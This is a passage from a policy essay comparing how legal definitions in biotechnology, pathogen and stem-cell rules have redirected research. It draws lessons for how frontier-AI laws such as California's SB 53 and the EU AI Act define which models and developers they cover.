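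Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, especially alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and testing, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. They found particularly large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, addictive or persuasive features, made-up answers and copyright.

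The dates are wrong for the laws to be the main cause of this, although it matches their boundaries well. The sample ends in March 2025, five months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and six months before California passed SB 53. Companies could have been preparing for the AI Act, but they had a more immediate reason to work on alignment, because the same techniques make a chatbot more helpful and easier to sell. Published papers also leave out internal research, and a company may prefer not to publish evidence that its product is addictive or breaches copyright.

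The second study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), looked at evaluations instead of papers. Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers who label data or moderate content. They also interviewed developers about what they chose to report.

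Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders had covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously than developers had. But outsiders can't fully replace developers' reporting, because only the developer knows where its data came from, what it paid content moderators or how much energy training used.

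The interviews are the best evidence in either study that the law might matter. Developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them. These are developers' own accounts, not a measured effect, and they may find it convenient to blame a lack of regulation. Still, the interviews suggest that a legal duty could fill gaps that outside researchers can't. The AI Act already requires many developers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy use. They must give this information to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish it, so the duty may produce better records without helping outside researchers.

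Lack of data is a problem even for the subjects that outsiders can study. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A researcher who tests it with 10,000 realistic conversations has a probability of only

1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or 1%, of seeing even one case. If the service handles 100 million conversations a day, about 100 users a day receive the dangerous advice. The company could find these cases in its logs, but an outsider usually couldn't. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving outside researchers more access to data from models in use.

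Companies do study ordinary use when they have a reason to. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional dependence on ChatGPT that combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions with a four-week experiment on about 1,000 people. No frontier-AI law required this research, and no outside group could have analysed those interactions without OpenAI's help.

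Other laws cover some of the subjects that frontier-AI laws leave out. European data-protection law can require a company to assess privacy risks before it starts a project, and anti-discrimination law applies to an employer whether or not it uses AI. These laws can lead to research, but they have scope definitions too. For example, New York City has required employers since July 2023 to publish independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found audits from only 18.

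Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. This is closer to a research gap created by a definition than anything in the frontier-AI laws, because the audits are the main source of public evidence about bias in these tools and employers can avoid publishing one by giving a manager the final decision.

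Supporters of narrow frontier-AI laws can reply that somebody has to set priorities. The EU's evaluation unit is small, and few specialists can judge whether a model would help build a biological weapon. An unfair hiring decision can be appealed or compensated, at least in principle, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone understood what had happened. It makes sense for a small public body to spend most of its time on pandemic risk.

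The argument is less persuasive for the companies. Studying bias and medical advice requires statisticians, doctors and social scientists, whom a laboratory would not otherwise assign to biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can hire for both kinds of research. For such a company, studying ordinary harms mainly means spending money and risking embarrassing results, and a narrow law lets it avoid both.

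## What happened to biology research when the law redrew its categories?

Some legal definitions in biology changed abruptly enough for researchers to measure the effects. After a funding rule in 2001, American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% below its expected level, then largely caught up. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after new security laws, but produced far fewer papers per dollar. Crop developers learned to make engineered plants that the American rules did not cover, though the evidence comes mostly from counting letters to a government department.

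### Process and product

A law on genetically engineered crops can define what it covers by process (how breeders made the plant) or by product (what the finished plant is like, such as whether it might become a weed). Under a process definition, the law can cover one of two plants with identical DNA and not the other. If the law uses a product definition, someone has to examine the plant to find out whether the law applies.

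The United States officially prefers product definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes this as a central principle of American policy since 1986. But the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had no law written for genetic engineering, so it used its powers over plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants or make them sick. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the resulting rules cover an engineered plant if a plant pest supplied the new DNA, received it or carried it into the cell, or if officials have reason to believe that the plant itself is a pest.

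For years this test covered most engineered crops, because developers usually relied on *Agrobacterium*. This soil bacterium causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its DNA into their cells. Developers remove the tumour genes and add a useful gene, which the bacterium inserts instead. The bacterium can no longer cause tumours, but it still counts as a plant pest.

A developer whose plant is covered has to get a permit or file a simpler notification before growing it outdoors. To sell it without restrictions, the developer has to petition USDA and show that the plant poses no plant-pest risk.

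### Gene guns and pest-free DNA

Developers can also use a gene gun, which fires tiny metal particles coated with DNA into plant cells. If none of that DNA comes from a plant pest, the plant normally falls outside the rules. Scotts, a lawn-care company, used this method to make a Kentucky bluegrass that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. It took the DNA from rice, maize and thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories. In July 2011 USDA told Scotts that the rules did not cover the grass.

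The company's history suggests that it designed the bluegrass with the rules in mind. Scotts had earlier developed a glyphosate-tolerant bentgrass for golf courses, which spread from field trials in Oregon, and in 2007 it agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty. Scotts used a gene gun for both grasses, but the bentgrass's resistance gene came from a strain of *Agrobacterium*, so the rules covered it. For the bluegrass, Scotts took the DNA from other sources.

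*Genetically engineered crops that fly under the US regulatory radar* (Camacho, Van Deynze, Chi-Ham and colleagues, 2014) collects 26 letters in which developers asked USDA whether its rules applied to a product or technique. The letters cover two decades, but 20 of them date from 2010 to 2012. In 2012, for the first time, USDA placed more products outside the rules in reply to such letters than it released through petitions.

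Two fruits in the collection show how much the method mattered. Wageningen University in the Netherlands used *Agrobacterium* to add genes from compatible apples that made its apples resistant to a disease called scab, and USDA decided that the rules covered those apples. The University of Florida used a gene gun to add grape genes that increased the pigment in its grapes, and USDA decided that the rules did not apply.

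Nine of the 26 letters concerned plants made with gene guns, and all of those plants fell outside the rules. These letters are only limited evidence of a general switch to gene guns, because eight of them concerned grasses and came from two companies. Scotts sent three, and Ceres, which was developing switchgrass for fuel, sent five. Grasses were difficult to modify with *Agrobacterium* for many years, so both companies had a technical reason to prefer gene guns. The use of pest-free DNA is better evidence of a switch, because the usual components from plant pests worked well, although patents on some of them may also have influenced the choice.

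Camacho and colleagues say only that avoiding the rules "may be a deliberate strategy" for smaller developers, and they have no comparison group. One could test the idea by comparing American developers' methods with those used in countries without a plant-pest rule.

The cost of regulation gave developers a reason to avoid it. Conko, Kershen and colleagues (2016) blame the expense of field trials and approvals for keeping many promising varieties off the market in *A risk-based approach to the regulation of genetically engineered organisms*. They were arguing for looser rules on low-risk crops, but their explanation fits Camacho and colleagues' finding that many of the letters came from public institutions and small or medium-sized companies, which can least afford a long approval.

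Switching methods also reduced how much anyone had to study the plants' risks. When a company files a petition, USDA assesses the plant and publishes its reasoning, but Scotts did not need to file one for the bluegrass. A grass that survives weedkiller and spreads its pollen on the wind raises environmental questions, whichever organism its DNA came from. Genetic Literacy Project's *Is there gap in federal regulation of newer GMOs?* (2015) lists a glyphosate-resistant tall fescue and a denser pine tree among other plants that companies could grow without an environmental analysis.

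### The American rule of 2020 and its annulment

In May 2020 USDA replaced the plant-pest test with a rule based more on the finished plant. The rule exempted some plants that breeders could have developed conventionally and introduced a review to screen the others for plausible pest risks. USDA reported that these reviews averaged about 41 days and that small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants.

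Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt. The Consumer Federation of America complained in *Trump Administration’s USDA Limits Oversight of Genetically Engineered and Gene Edited Crops* (2020) that developers did not have to notify the USDA. Without notification, officials and outside researchers might not know that a plant existed, which would make it hard to study.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule going forward because USDA had broken the law on how agencies make rules. APHIS, the department's inspection service, brought back the earlier process, including the letters of inquiry. A plant's legal status can therefore again depend on whether its developer used a gene gun or *Agrobacterium*.

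USDA has been considering a replacement, and in May 2026 it asked the public whether its plant-pest rules should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all. A narrower interim rule is further along, having reached the White House budget office by June (Chemical Facility Security News, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*, 2026). It would exempt plants that the Environmental Protection Agency already regulates and products that USDA has already reviewed and released. The rule does not appear to have taken effect by early December. In November, USDA was still handling a petition for an insect-resistant maize under the old process (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

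The introduction and annulment of the 2020 rule would make a useful natural experiment. If American developers choose their methods to suit the legal test, they should have used *Agrobacterium* and plant-pest DNA more while the rule was in force and less since its annulment. Nobody appears to have checked this yet.

### Gene editing in Europe

European law has relied more openly on process. A 2001 directive requires authorisation for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) but exempts plants made by older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. Newer tools such as CRISPR let breeders change DNA at a chosen place. Many argued that this was also mutagenesis and should be exempt.

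On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption in the GMO directive did not cover techniques that had appeared, or had mostly been developed, since the directive was adopted. A breeder could still irradiate seeds and cause many unknown mutations without a GMO authorisation, but needed one after changing a single letter of DNA with CRISPR. If the two methods produce the same DNA sequence, no laboratory test can show which one the breeder used.

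The ruling immediately affected a field trial of gene-edited maize that VIB, a Belgian research institute, was already running. Officials had not treated it as a GMO trial, but after the ruling it had to meet the GMO rules. One trial doesn't show how much research the ruling prevented, and European field trials as a whole are also a poor measure of this. Applications to grow engineered crops had fallen to a low level well before 2018, under the existing rules and strong public opposition, so the ruling could not have reduced them much further.

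The most specific evidence on investment is a survey of plant-breeding companies published in 2020 by Petra Jorasch of Euroseeds, the European seed industry association. About 40% of the smaller companies and 33% of the large ones said they had stopped or reduced research with the new techniques after the ruling. These companies wanted the law changed and knew that a large number would help. The survey also didn't compare them with similar companies outside Europe. I think some reduction is likely, because a company has little reason to develop a seed it doesn't expect to sell, but the survey can't show how large the reduction was. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the old rules "investment-choking", but this is a legal commentator's judgement, not a measurement.

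In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the EU's GMO law was not fit for gene-edited plants. The EU adopted a new law on 17 June 2026, which entered into force on 16 July. According to the Commission, the new law will apply from 17 July 2028, and the existing GMO rules cover gene-edited plants until then. Any recovery in European research could begin before that date, since companies can start developing seeds now for sale in 2028.

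### Twenty changes per genome

The new law divides plants made with certain new techniques into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, the law treats them much like ordinary plants. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) describes this as a move from regulating plants by how breeders made them to regulating them by their final genetic make-up.

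The numbers are in an annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). A category 1 plant may have at most 20 genetic changes per "monoploid genome", meaning one basic set of chromosomes. The limit for the whole plant rises with the number of sets, so

maximum changes = 20 × number of chromosome sets

Tomatoes normally have two sets, which gives a limit of 40. Bread wheat has six, which gives 120.

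The rules also limit each change. A breeder who edits a plant's own DNA may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, at one place, but may delete any number. No more than three of these edits may fall within the protein-coding part of a single gene. Breeders may also insert longer stretches of DNA from plants they could have crossed with the crop, as long as the insertion does not break up an existing gene in a way unknown in conventional breeding.

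These limits measure how closely a plant resembles conventionally bred ones, which isn't a direct measure of danger. A single deletion might make a plant more toxic than 50 other edits would. France's food-safety agency argued in 2023 that the Commission's original limits lacked a clear scientific basis, but the EU's food-safety authority disagreed in 2024. Under the final version, plants bred to tolerate herbicides and plants that produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however few edits they have.

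The numerical limit could affect how breeders design plants. A breeder with 45 useful edits in a tomato has a reason to drop five, even if all 45 are harmless. Excluding herbicide tolerance may affect the choice of research subject more, because breeders can't get around the exclusion by making fewer edits. The law also still depends partly on the process used. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, plants with genes from species they could not cross with remain under the old rules, as do gene-edited animals and microorganisms.

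Unusually, the law requires the Commission and national governments to monitor the effects of part of its own definition, the exclusion of those two traits from category 1. If they collect data from before 2028 and also follow breeders outside Europe, they could produce much better evidence than anyone has on the 2018 ruling.

### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

American security laws list some of the most dangerous microbes and toxins as "select agents". When Congress created the system in 1996, it required laboratories to register before sending or receiving these agents. *Pathogen Security*, an article on the history of the rules, notes that Congress also told officials to keep them available for legitimate research.

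The rules became much stricter after somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* reports that the USA PATRIOT Act of that year restricted who could have access to select agents. A second law followed in 2002, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* explains that the resulting regulation covers possession and use as well as transfers. Scientists had to pass background checks, and their institutions had to pay for security and detailed records.

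Many researchers feared that laboratories would give up the work. Dias, Reyes-González and colleagues tested this in a 2010 paper in the journal *PNAS*. They analysed publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

The field grew after 2002, with more papers each year, more authors and more newcomers. Collaboration between organisations also increased, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the microbes. However, authors came and went faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

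Cost changed the most. Dias and colleagues estimated that each paper on a select agent required roughly two to five times as much American research money as before. The number of papers could still rise because the government had greatly increased its spending on defence against biological weapons. For example, if funding grows tenfold and the cost per paper grows fivefold, researchers publish twice as many papers.

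Security rules probably account for some of the extra cost, but the new money may also account for much of it. Grants paid for vaccine development, which yields fewer papers than basic research, and papers can appear years after the money. Sudden funding increases also tend to reach less productive projects. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge in funding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the money, and I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

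The changes in international collaboration are also hard to attribute to the law. American scientists wrote more papers on Ebola with foreign colleagues. Joint work on anthrax declined in studies that did not require live, dangerous bacteria, although the access rules should have burdened those studies least. Perhaps institutions became cautious about anything connected with anthrax, including work outside the legal definition. American groups may also have needed foreign partners less once they had more money at home.

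The paper ends only a few years after the laws, so it does not show a recovery in cost per publication. Other countries would make useful comparisons. France, for instance, adopted particularly strict rules backed by criminal penalties, and *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* calls for an evaluation of how such rules have affected anthrax research over the long term.

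### Gain of function

In virology, a "gain-of-function" experiment gives a virus a new or stronger ability. The term could describe much ordinary research, including growing a virus in unfamiliar cells until it adapts to them. The political dispute over such experiments began in 2011, when two laboratories reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets.

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. It asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects.

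Some of the paused projects had a different purpose from the ferret experiments. The MERS virus does not make ordinary mice ill, so researchers were adapting it to mice to test vaccines and drugs. The work fell within the definition because it made the virus more harmful to a mammal, although a virus adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, eventually let 10 of the 21 projects continue, five on MERS and five on influenza. The others had to wait until at least December 2017, when the government lifted the pause and introduced a new review.

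Officials have since changed the definition three times.

| Policy | Organisms covered | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen, if the result is likely to spread uncontrollably among people and be highly virulent | More transmissible or more virulent |
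| 2024 policy | Any pathogen, if the result is likely to spread uncontrollably and cause moderate to severe disease | More transmissible, more virulent or better able to escape existing immunity |
| 2025 executive order | Any disease-causing agent or toxin, if the consequences for society could be significant | Any of seven outcomes, including resistance to treatment and a wider range of hosts |

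The 2017 framework dropped the list of viruses but set a high threshold for severity. The health department reviewed only three projects under it in the first few years. The NIH had also funded experiments with bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, but decided these did not need the review because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people. Critics thought this defeated the purpose of the review, since such experiments may reveal whether an altered virus can infect people.

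The 2024 policy lowered the threshold to "moderate to severe" disease. It took effect on 6 May 2025, a day after President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The wider definition could cover very different work. The 2014 pause did not apply to a laboratory that grows drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to learn how resistance develops, but that laboratory would have to consider whether the 2025 order did. *Nature* reported that summer that the NIH was suspending dozens of pathogen studies.

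Because the pauses worked through public money, the NIH could count the projects it stopped, but not the proposals that scientists never wrote because they expected a refusal, or the projects they redesigned. No study with a good comparison group appears to have measured those effects. Some of the research recovered. By 2019, more than four years after the pause began, the government had approved new work by both laboratories that did the ferret experiments.

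### The 21 stem-cell lines

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell. Researchers obtain them from embryos a few days old, usually destroying the embryo, and grow them into "lines" that can multiply indefinitely in the laboratory. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund embryonic stem cell research only on lines that already existed. Officials initially said there were more than 60, but only 21 became available to researchers.

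This policy allowed the first federal funding for such research, as Furman, Murray and Stern note in an early draft of *Growing Stem Cells*. ITIF (2012), an American think tank, wrongly described it as a ban on federal funding. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work separate from anything the federal government paid for.

The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that to separate the work, researchers had to raise private money and set up another laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, said he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other work.

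The final version of *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how far the policy set American research back. It uses citations to follow how research builds on earlier papers. To isolate the policy's effect, it uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't.

Suppose American papers on a subject rise from 50 to 100 a year after a new rule, while papers from other countries rise from 50 to 160. The American shortfall is then

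1 − (100 / 50) / (160 / 50) = 0.375

or 37.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how research can fall far behind its expected level while still growing. The calculation assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the rule.

Furman and colleagues found a shortfall of 35 to 40%, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Their design is the strongest of any study of these rules on biology research, because scientists had not expected the form the policy took and so could not have adjusted to it in advance. One weakness is that foreign governments may have increased their funding to take advantage of the American restrictions. That would enlarge the gap even if American scientists had done nothing differently.

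American research began to catch up after 2003, led by scientists at elite institutions and those who worked with foreign partners. A well-known university could raise private money for a second laboratory, and a foreign partner might have access to newer cell lines. Researchers without either had fewer options, so the national total understates the effect on them.

### Why two lines dominated

In a 2009 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, Scott, McCormick and Owen-Smith found that most research on human embryonic stem cells relied on just two lines, H1 and H9, which James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin had created in 1998. *The Scientist* reported that researchers had developed more than 600 new lines since 2001, but that these had contributed little to the literature because they were ineligible for federal funding.

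Relying on two lines is risky because each comes from a single embryo. A result might reflect that embryo's genes or how a laboratory grew the cells, rather than stem cells in general. Mahendra Rao of the biotechnology company Invitrogen said that better new lines were "essentially frozen out" and that many experiments would have benefited from more of them. The scientific point is sound, although his company sold products for stem-cell research and so had a commercial interest in a larger field.

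The funding rule can explain why scientists neglected the 600 new lines, but not fully why they preferred two of the 21 eligible ones, because all 21 qualified for the same money. H1 and H9 were among the first lines anyone had made, and every study that used them gave the next researcher more results to compare with. These advantages would have favoured them even without the policy. Scott and colleagues describe how research concentrated on the two lines but have no comparison that separates the policy's effect from the effect of these advantages.

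President Obama removed the 2001 limit in March 2009, and many more stem cell lines became eligible for federal funding. H1 and H9 remained among the most widely used for years. The amount of research recovered faster than its variety, probably because laboratories already had experience with these two lines and didn't want to repeat years of work on others.

### What carries over to AI

The American crop rule is the closest match to a compute cutoff. Developers had to give the government evidence about the risks of any plant the rule covered, but they could often avoid this by choosing a different method. AI developers can similarly reduce the compute that counts towards a cutoff without giving up much capability. The crop case shows that companies will look for such methods when approval is expensive, but not how many AI companies would do so, because reporting on a model is much cheaper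 than years of field trials.

The pathogen and stem-cell rules are poorer guides to the effects of AI laws because they burdened the research itself. Scientists needed clearance to handle anthrax, or private money to study a new stem-cell line, so the rules should have reduced the research they covered or made it more expensive. AI laws mostly require companies to test the systems they cover, and Europe exempts much academic work. These laws should therefore increase research on those systems, if they affect it at all. The 35 to 40% shortfall in stem-cell research shows that scientists respond quickly to a legal category, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict the effect of SB 53.

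A few AI rules resemble the biological ones. Export licences for model weights, for example, would burden research directly, much as the select-agent rules do. Public funders could also concentrate safety research on a few risks or models by paying only for those, and the history of the H1 and H9 stem cell lines suggests that researchers might keep that narrow focus even after the funding rule ended.

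The effects of AI laws will be harder to measure. Biologists publish most of their work, so Dias and colleagues could count papers and Furman and colleagues could follow citations. A count of papers would miss the evaluations that AI companies keep private. Research might also recover differently, because an American biologist who lost federal support could sometimes find a foundation or a foreign partner, but a safety researcher who needs the weights of a closed model can normally get them only from its developer.

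## Can definitions be written so that they distort research less?

Legislators can remove many of these distortions, but each remedy tends to create another. If a law covers models based on their capabilities instead of their training compute, developers no longer gain by training a slightly smaller model, but they may gain by not testing what their models can do. Changing the duties a law imposes can help as much as changing its definition. For instance, a developer that must report on all its models every six months has little reason to keep any one of them below a threshold.

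### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only to select models for a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also supports using compute as an initial filter. Under a two-stage law, developers would run a short set of screening tests on every model above a fairly low compute cutoff, and the full duties would apply only to models that showed dangerous abilities.

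Screening makes a low cutoff affordable. Suppose 60 models exceed 10^25 operations and 10 of those exceed 10^26. A screening test costs $200,000, a full evaluation costs $5 million, and 12 models do well enough on dangerous tasks to need one. The developers together spend

(60 × $0.2 million) + (12 × $5 million) = $72 million

Fully evaluating all 60 models would cost $300 million. Fully evaluating only the ten largest would cost $50 million but would miss at least two of the 12 worrying models.

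A low first cutoff is also harder for laboratories to stay under. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, cutting a model's training from 10^26 to 10^25 operations raises the reducible part of its error by about 41%. Few laboratories would accept that much extra error to avoid a $200,000 test.

The screening test is the new weak point. If it consists of questions about virology, developers have a reason to keep their models' virology scores down. Some might do this by removing dangerous material from the training data, which could make the model safer. Others might train the model to refuse the questions, which does little for safety if users can undo the refusals. Researchers would also have a reason to concentrate on what the test measures, and dangers it doesn't measure would never trigger the second stage.

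### Definitions based on capability

A definition could use capabilities instead of compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written by Michelle Lopes Maldonado in August 2026, proposes such a definition for federal law. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to base the definition on the capabilities that create the risks frontier laws address. The testing body would consult companies and update the definition regularly.

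Maldonado objects to defining AI systems by compute mainly because two equally capable models can fall under different rules, for example when a developer distils a large model into a small one. A capability definition would treat both models alike, so developers would gain no legal advantage from such methods. It would also exempt large models with unremarkable capabilities, freeing their developers' safety staff for other work.

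The proposal leaves the hardest part to the center: deciding what level of ability counts and how to measure it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that anyone can yet do this well. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous, and such properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think much of a frontier law's value lies in gathering evidence about dangers before they are obvious. A law that applies only after someone has shown a model to be dangerous would come too late to gather that early evidence.

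Companies already use capability thresholds in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, and every policy METR studied for the original August 2024 report contained such thresholds. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to make large developers disclose when a model exceeded these thresholds. But a company that sets the threshold, designs the test and runs it has a lot of control over whether it must disclose anything.

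### Why a developer might not test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon. A good test costs $1 million. If the test finds the ability, the law requires safeguards and a delay that together cost $20 million. If the developer doesn't test and the model is dangerous, it expects to lose $15 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of testing is

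$1 million + (0.1 × $20 million) = $3 million

and the expected cost of not testing is

0.1 × $15 million = $1.5 million

The developer is better off not knowing whether its model needs the safeguards, even though the public could lose far more than $15 million. Legislators can give it a reason to test by reversing the default, so that the safeguards apply unless a test shows that the model doesn't need them.

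| Rule | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required only after a dangerous finding | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Safeguards required unless a test clears the model | $3 million | $20 million |

The European presumption of systemic risk resembles the second rule, because a developer keeps the duties until it rebuts the presumption.

Reversing the default produces tests, though not necessarily good ones. Imagine a weaker test that costs $500,000 and misses half of all dangerous models. Its expected cost to the developer is

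$0.5 million + (0.05 × $20 million) + (0.05 × $15 million) = $2.25 million

which is less than the $3 million for the good test. The developer would therefore choose the weaker one unless somebody else set the standard or did the testing. If a government institute ran the tests, the developer could no longer avoid a finding by not looking, but the institute would need enough staff to test every model that might qualify.

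### Definitions based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. It would cover any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development, or on compute. They expect this to include five to ten American firms, and compare it to American regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly.

One argument for a spending test concerns research that AI systems do themselves. Suppose a model above the compute cutoff discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a new model below the cutoff. A legislator would have to decide whether the law covers the second model too, and whether it still does if people or smaller models did part of the work. Failed training runs and models that keep learning while people use them raise similar questions. A spending test avoids these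 questions because it covers the developer regardless of how each model was made.

For safety research, the main advantage of covering laboratories according to their research budgets is that a laboratory could not exempt a model by training it with less compute or keeping it internal. The law could also address dangers that don't belong to any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the theft of valuable algorithms and sabotage of safety systems by the company's own staff. Few laboratories would cut their research budgets just to avoid reporting, because those budgets pay for their next products.

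Companies close to the threshold might still try to move costs elsewhere, for example by paying a separate firm to do some of the research. A badly drafted spending test could also penalise safety work. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion and a company spends $950 million on AI research, including $60 million on safety. Doubling its safety budget would raise the total to $1.01 billion and bring the company under the law. Legislators could exclude safety spending, much as the European guidelines leave evaluations out of the compute total, but companies would then have a reason to call more of their work safety research. Such claims would be hard to disprove, since training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

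A developer-based law can still miss small companies with strong models, such as DeepSeek. Research spending is a better measure for such a law than revenue or headcount, because it is closer to what a company needs to build an advanced model.

### "And" or "or"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the possible criteria into four groups: properties of the developer, costs such as compute, properties of the model such as test results, and impact such as the number of users. The report favours combining them, and so do Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. They regard compute as a useful first filter and think other criteria can cover what it misses.

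How a law combines its criteria matters at least as much as which ones it uses. If the law applies only to developers that meet every criterion, each added criterion gives them another way to avoid it. SB 53, for example, imposes its fullest duties only on developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence, a research company, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Its lack of revenue would have exempted it from those duties however large a model it trained.

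A law that applies to any company meeting just one of several criteria is much harder to avoid, but it also covers more companies that pose little danger. The maker of a small, popular homework app might qualify through its number of users and then have to assess whether its model could help build a nerve agent. Legislators could prevent this by attaching different duties to different criteria. It would be sensible to require research on bad advice or emotional dependence when a system has many users, but to base requirements for weapons tests on compute and capability. This would make the law more complicated, and a company might need several teams just to work out which parts apply.

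### How quickly a definition can change

Any fixed cutoff for training compute goes out of date, and its purpose determines whether it should be lowered or raised. A cutoff meant to track a given level of performance has to fall as algorithms improve. It might need to rise instead if the legislature wanted to cover only the few most capable models and the largest training runs kept growing. An official can't update the cutoff sensibly without knowing which purpose the legislature had in mind.

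| Procedure | Who makes the final decision | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| European delegated act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months for objections |
| Californian recommendation | The legislature | Usually until the January after a new bill passes |
| American agency rulemaking | The agency, subject to the courts | Six months to over four years |

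The European procedure is the fastest in principle, and Maldonado notes that the AI Act explicitly lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to use it. But the Commission has not yet used the procedure to change the 10^25 cutoff.

The California Department of Technology's annual reports on the thresholds in SB 53 begin in 2027 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If the first report recommends a change and the legislature passes it that autumn, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. A bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds of legislators support it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The legislature expected to need further changes, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks.

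An agency can use technical staff to revise a definition without waiting for a legislature. But opponents can challenge its rules in court. The US Department of Agriculture's 2020 crop rule lasted only four and a half years before a judge struck it down.

Developers have a fair argument for predictability, because they plan large training runs months ahead. If the law changed halfway through a run, a company might lack the staff or time to do the required tests properly. Evaluators need stability too, since a good test can take years to build. Legislators could help both groups by applying to each training run the definition in force when it begins, and by changing the definition on a fixed date each year.

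Lawmakers could write a formula into the law. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would not have to be debated every year. But a developer can't apply it without knowing its competitors' secret totals, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the resulting threshold.

Making a definition easy to update also makes it easy to weaken. A commission or agency under pressure from industry can raise a cutoff as quickly as it can lower one, while a legislature is slower to do either. If the cutoff is raised, researchers who built tests for the models it then excludes might lose their funding or access.

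In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how to implement SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. They propose letting companies design their own safety practices while the state verifies the results. They also warn that early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape the state's approach for years. This is a particular problem for the scope definition because most of the evidence will come from companies it already covers. If companies outside the definition are building dangerous models, the state may never see the evidence that would justify including them.

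### Reporting on a schedule

Many of SB 53's publication duties begin when a company releases a model. A company can therefore delay them by using the model internally for longer before release, when outsiders know least about it. Delaying release would not delay periodic reports. Anthropic's proposed federal framework takes this approach, with reports every six months.

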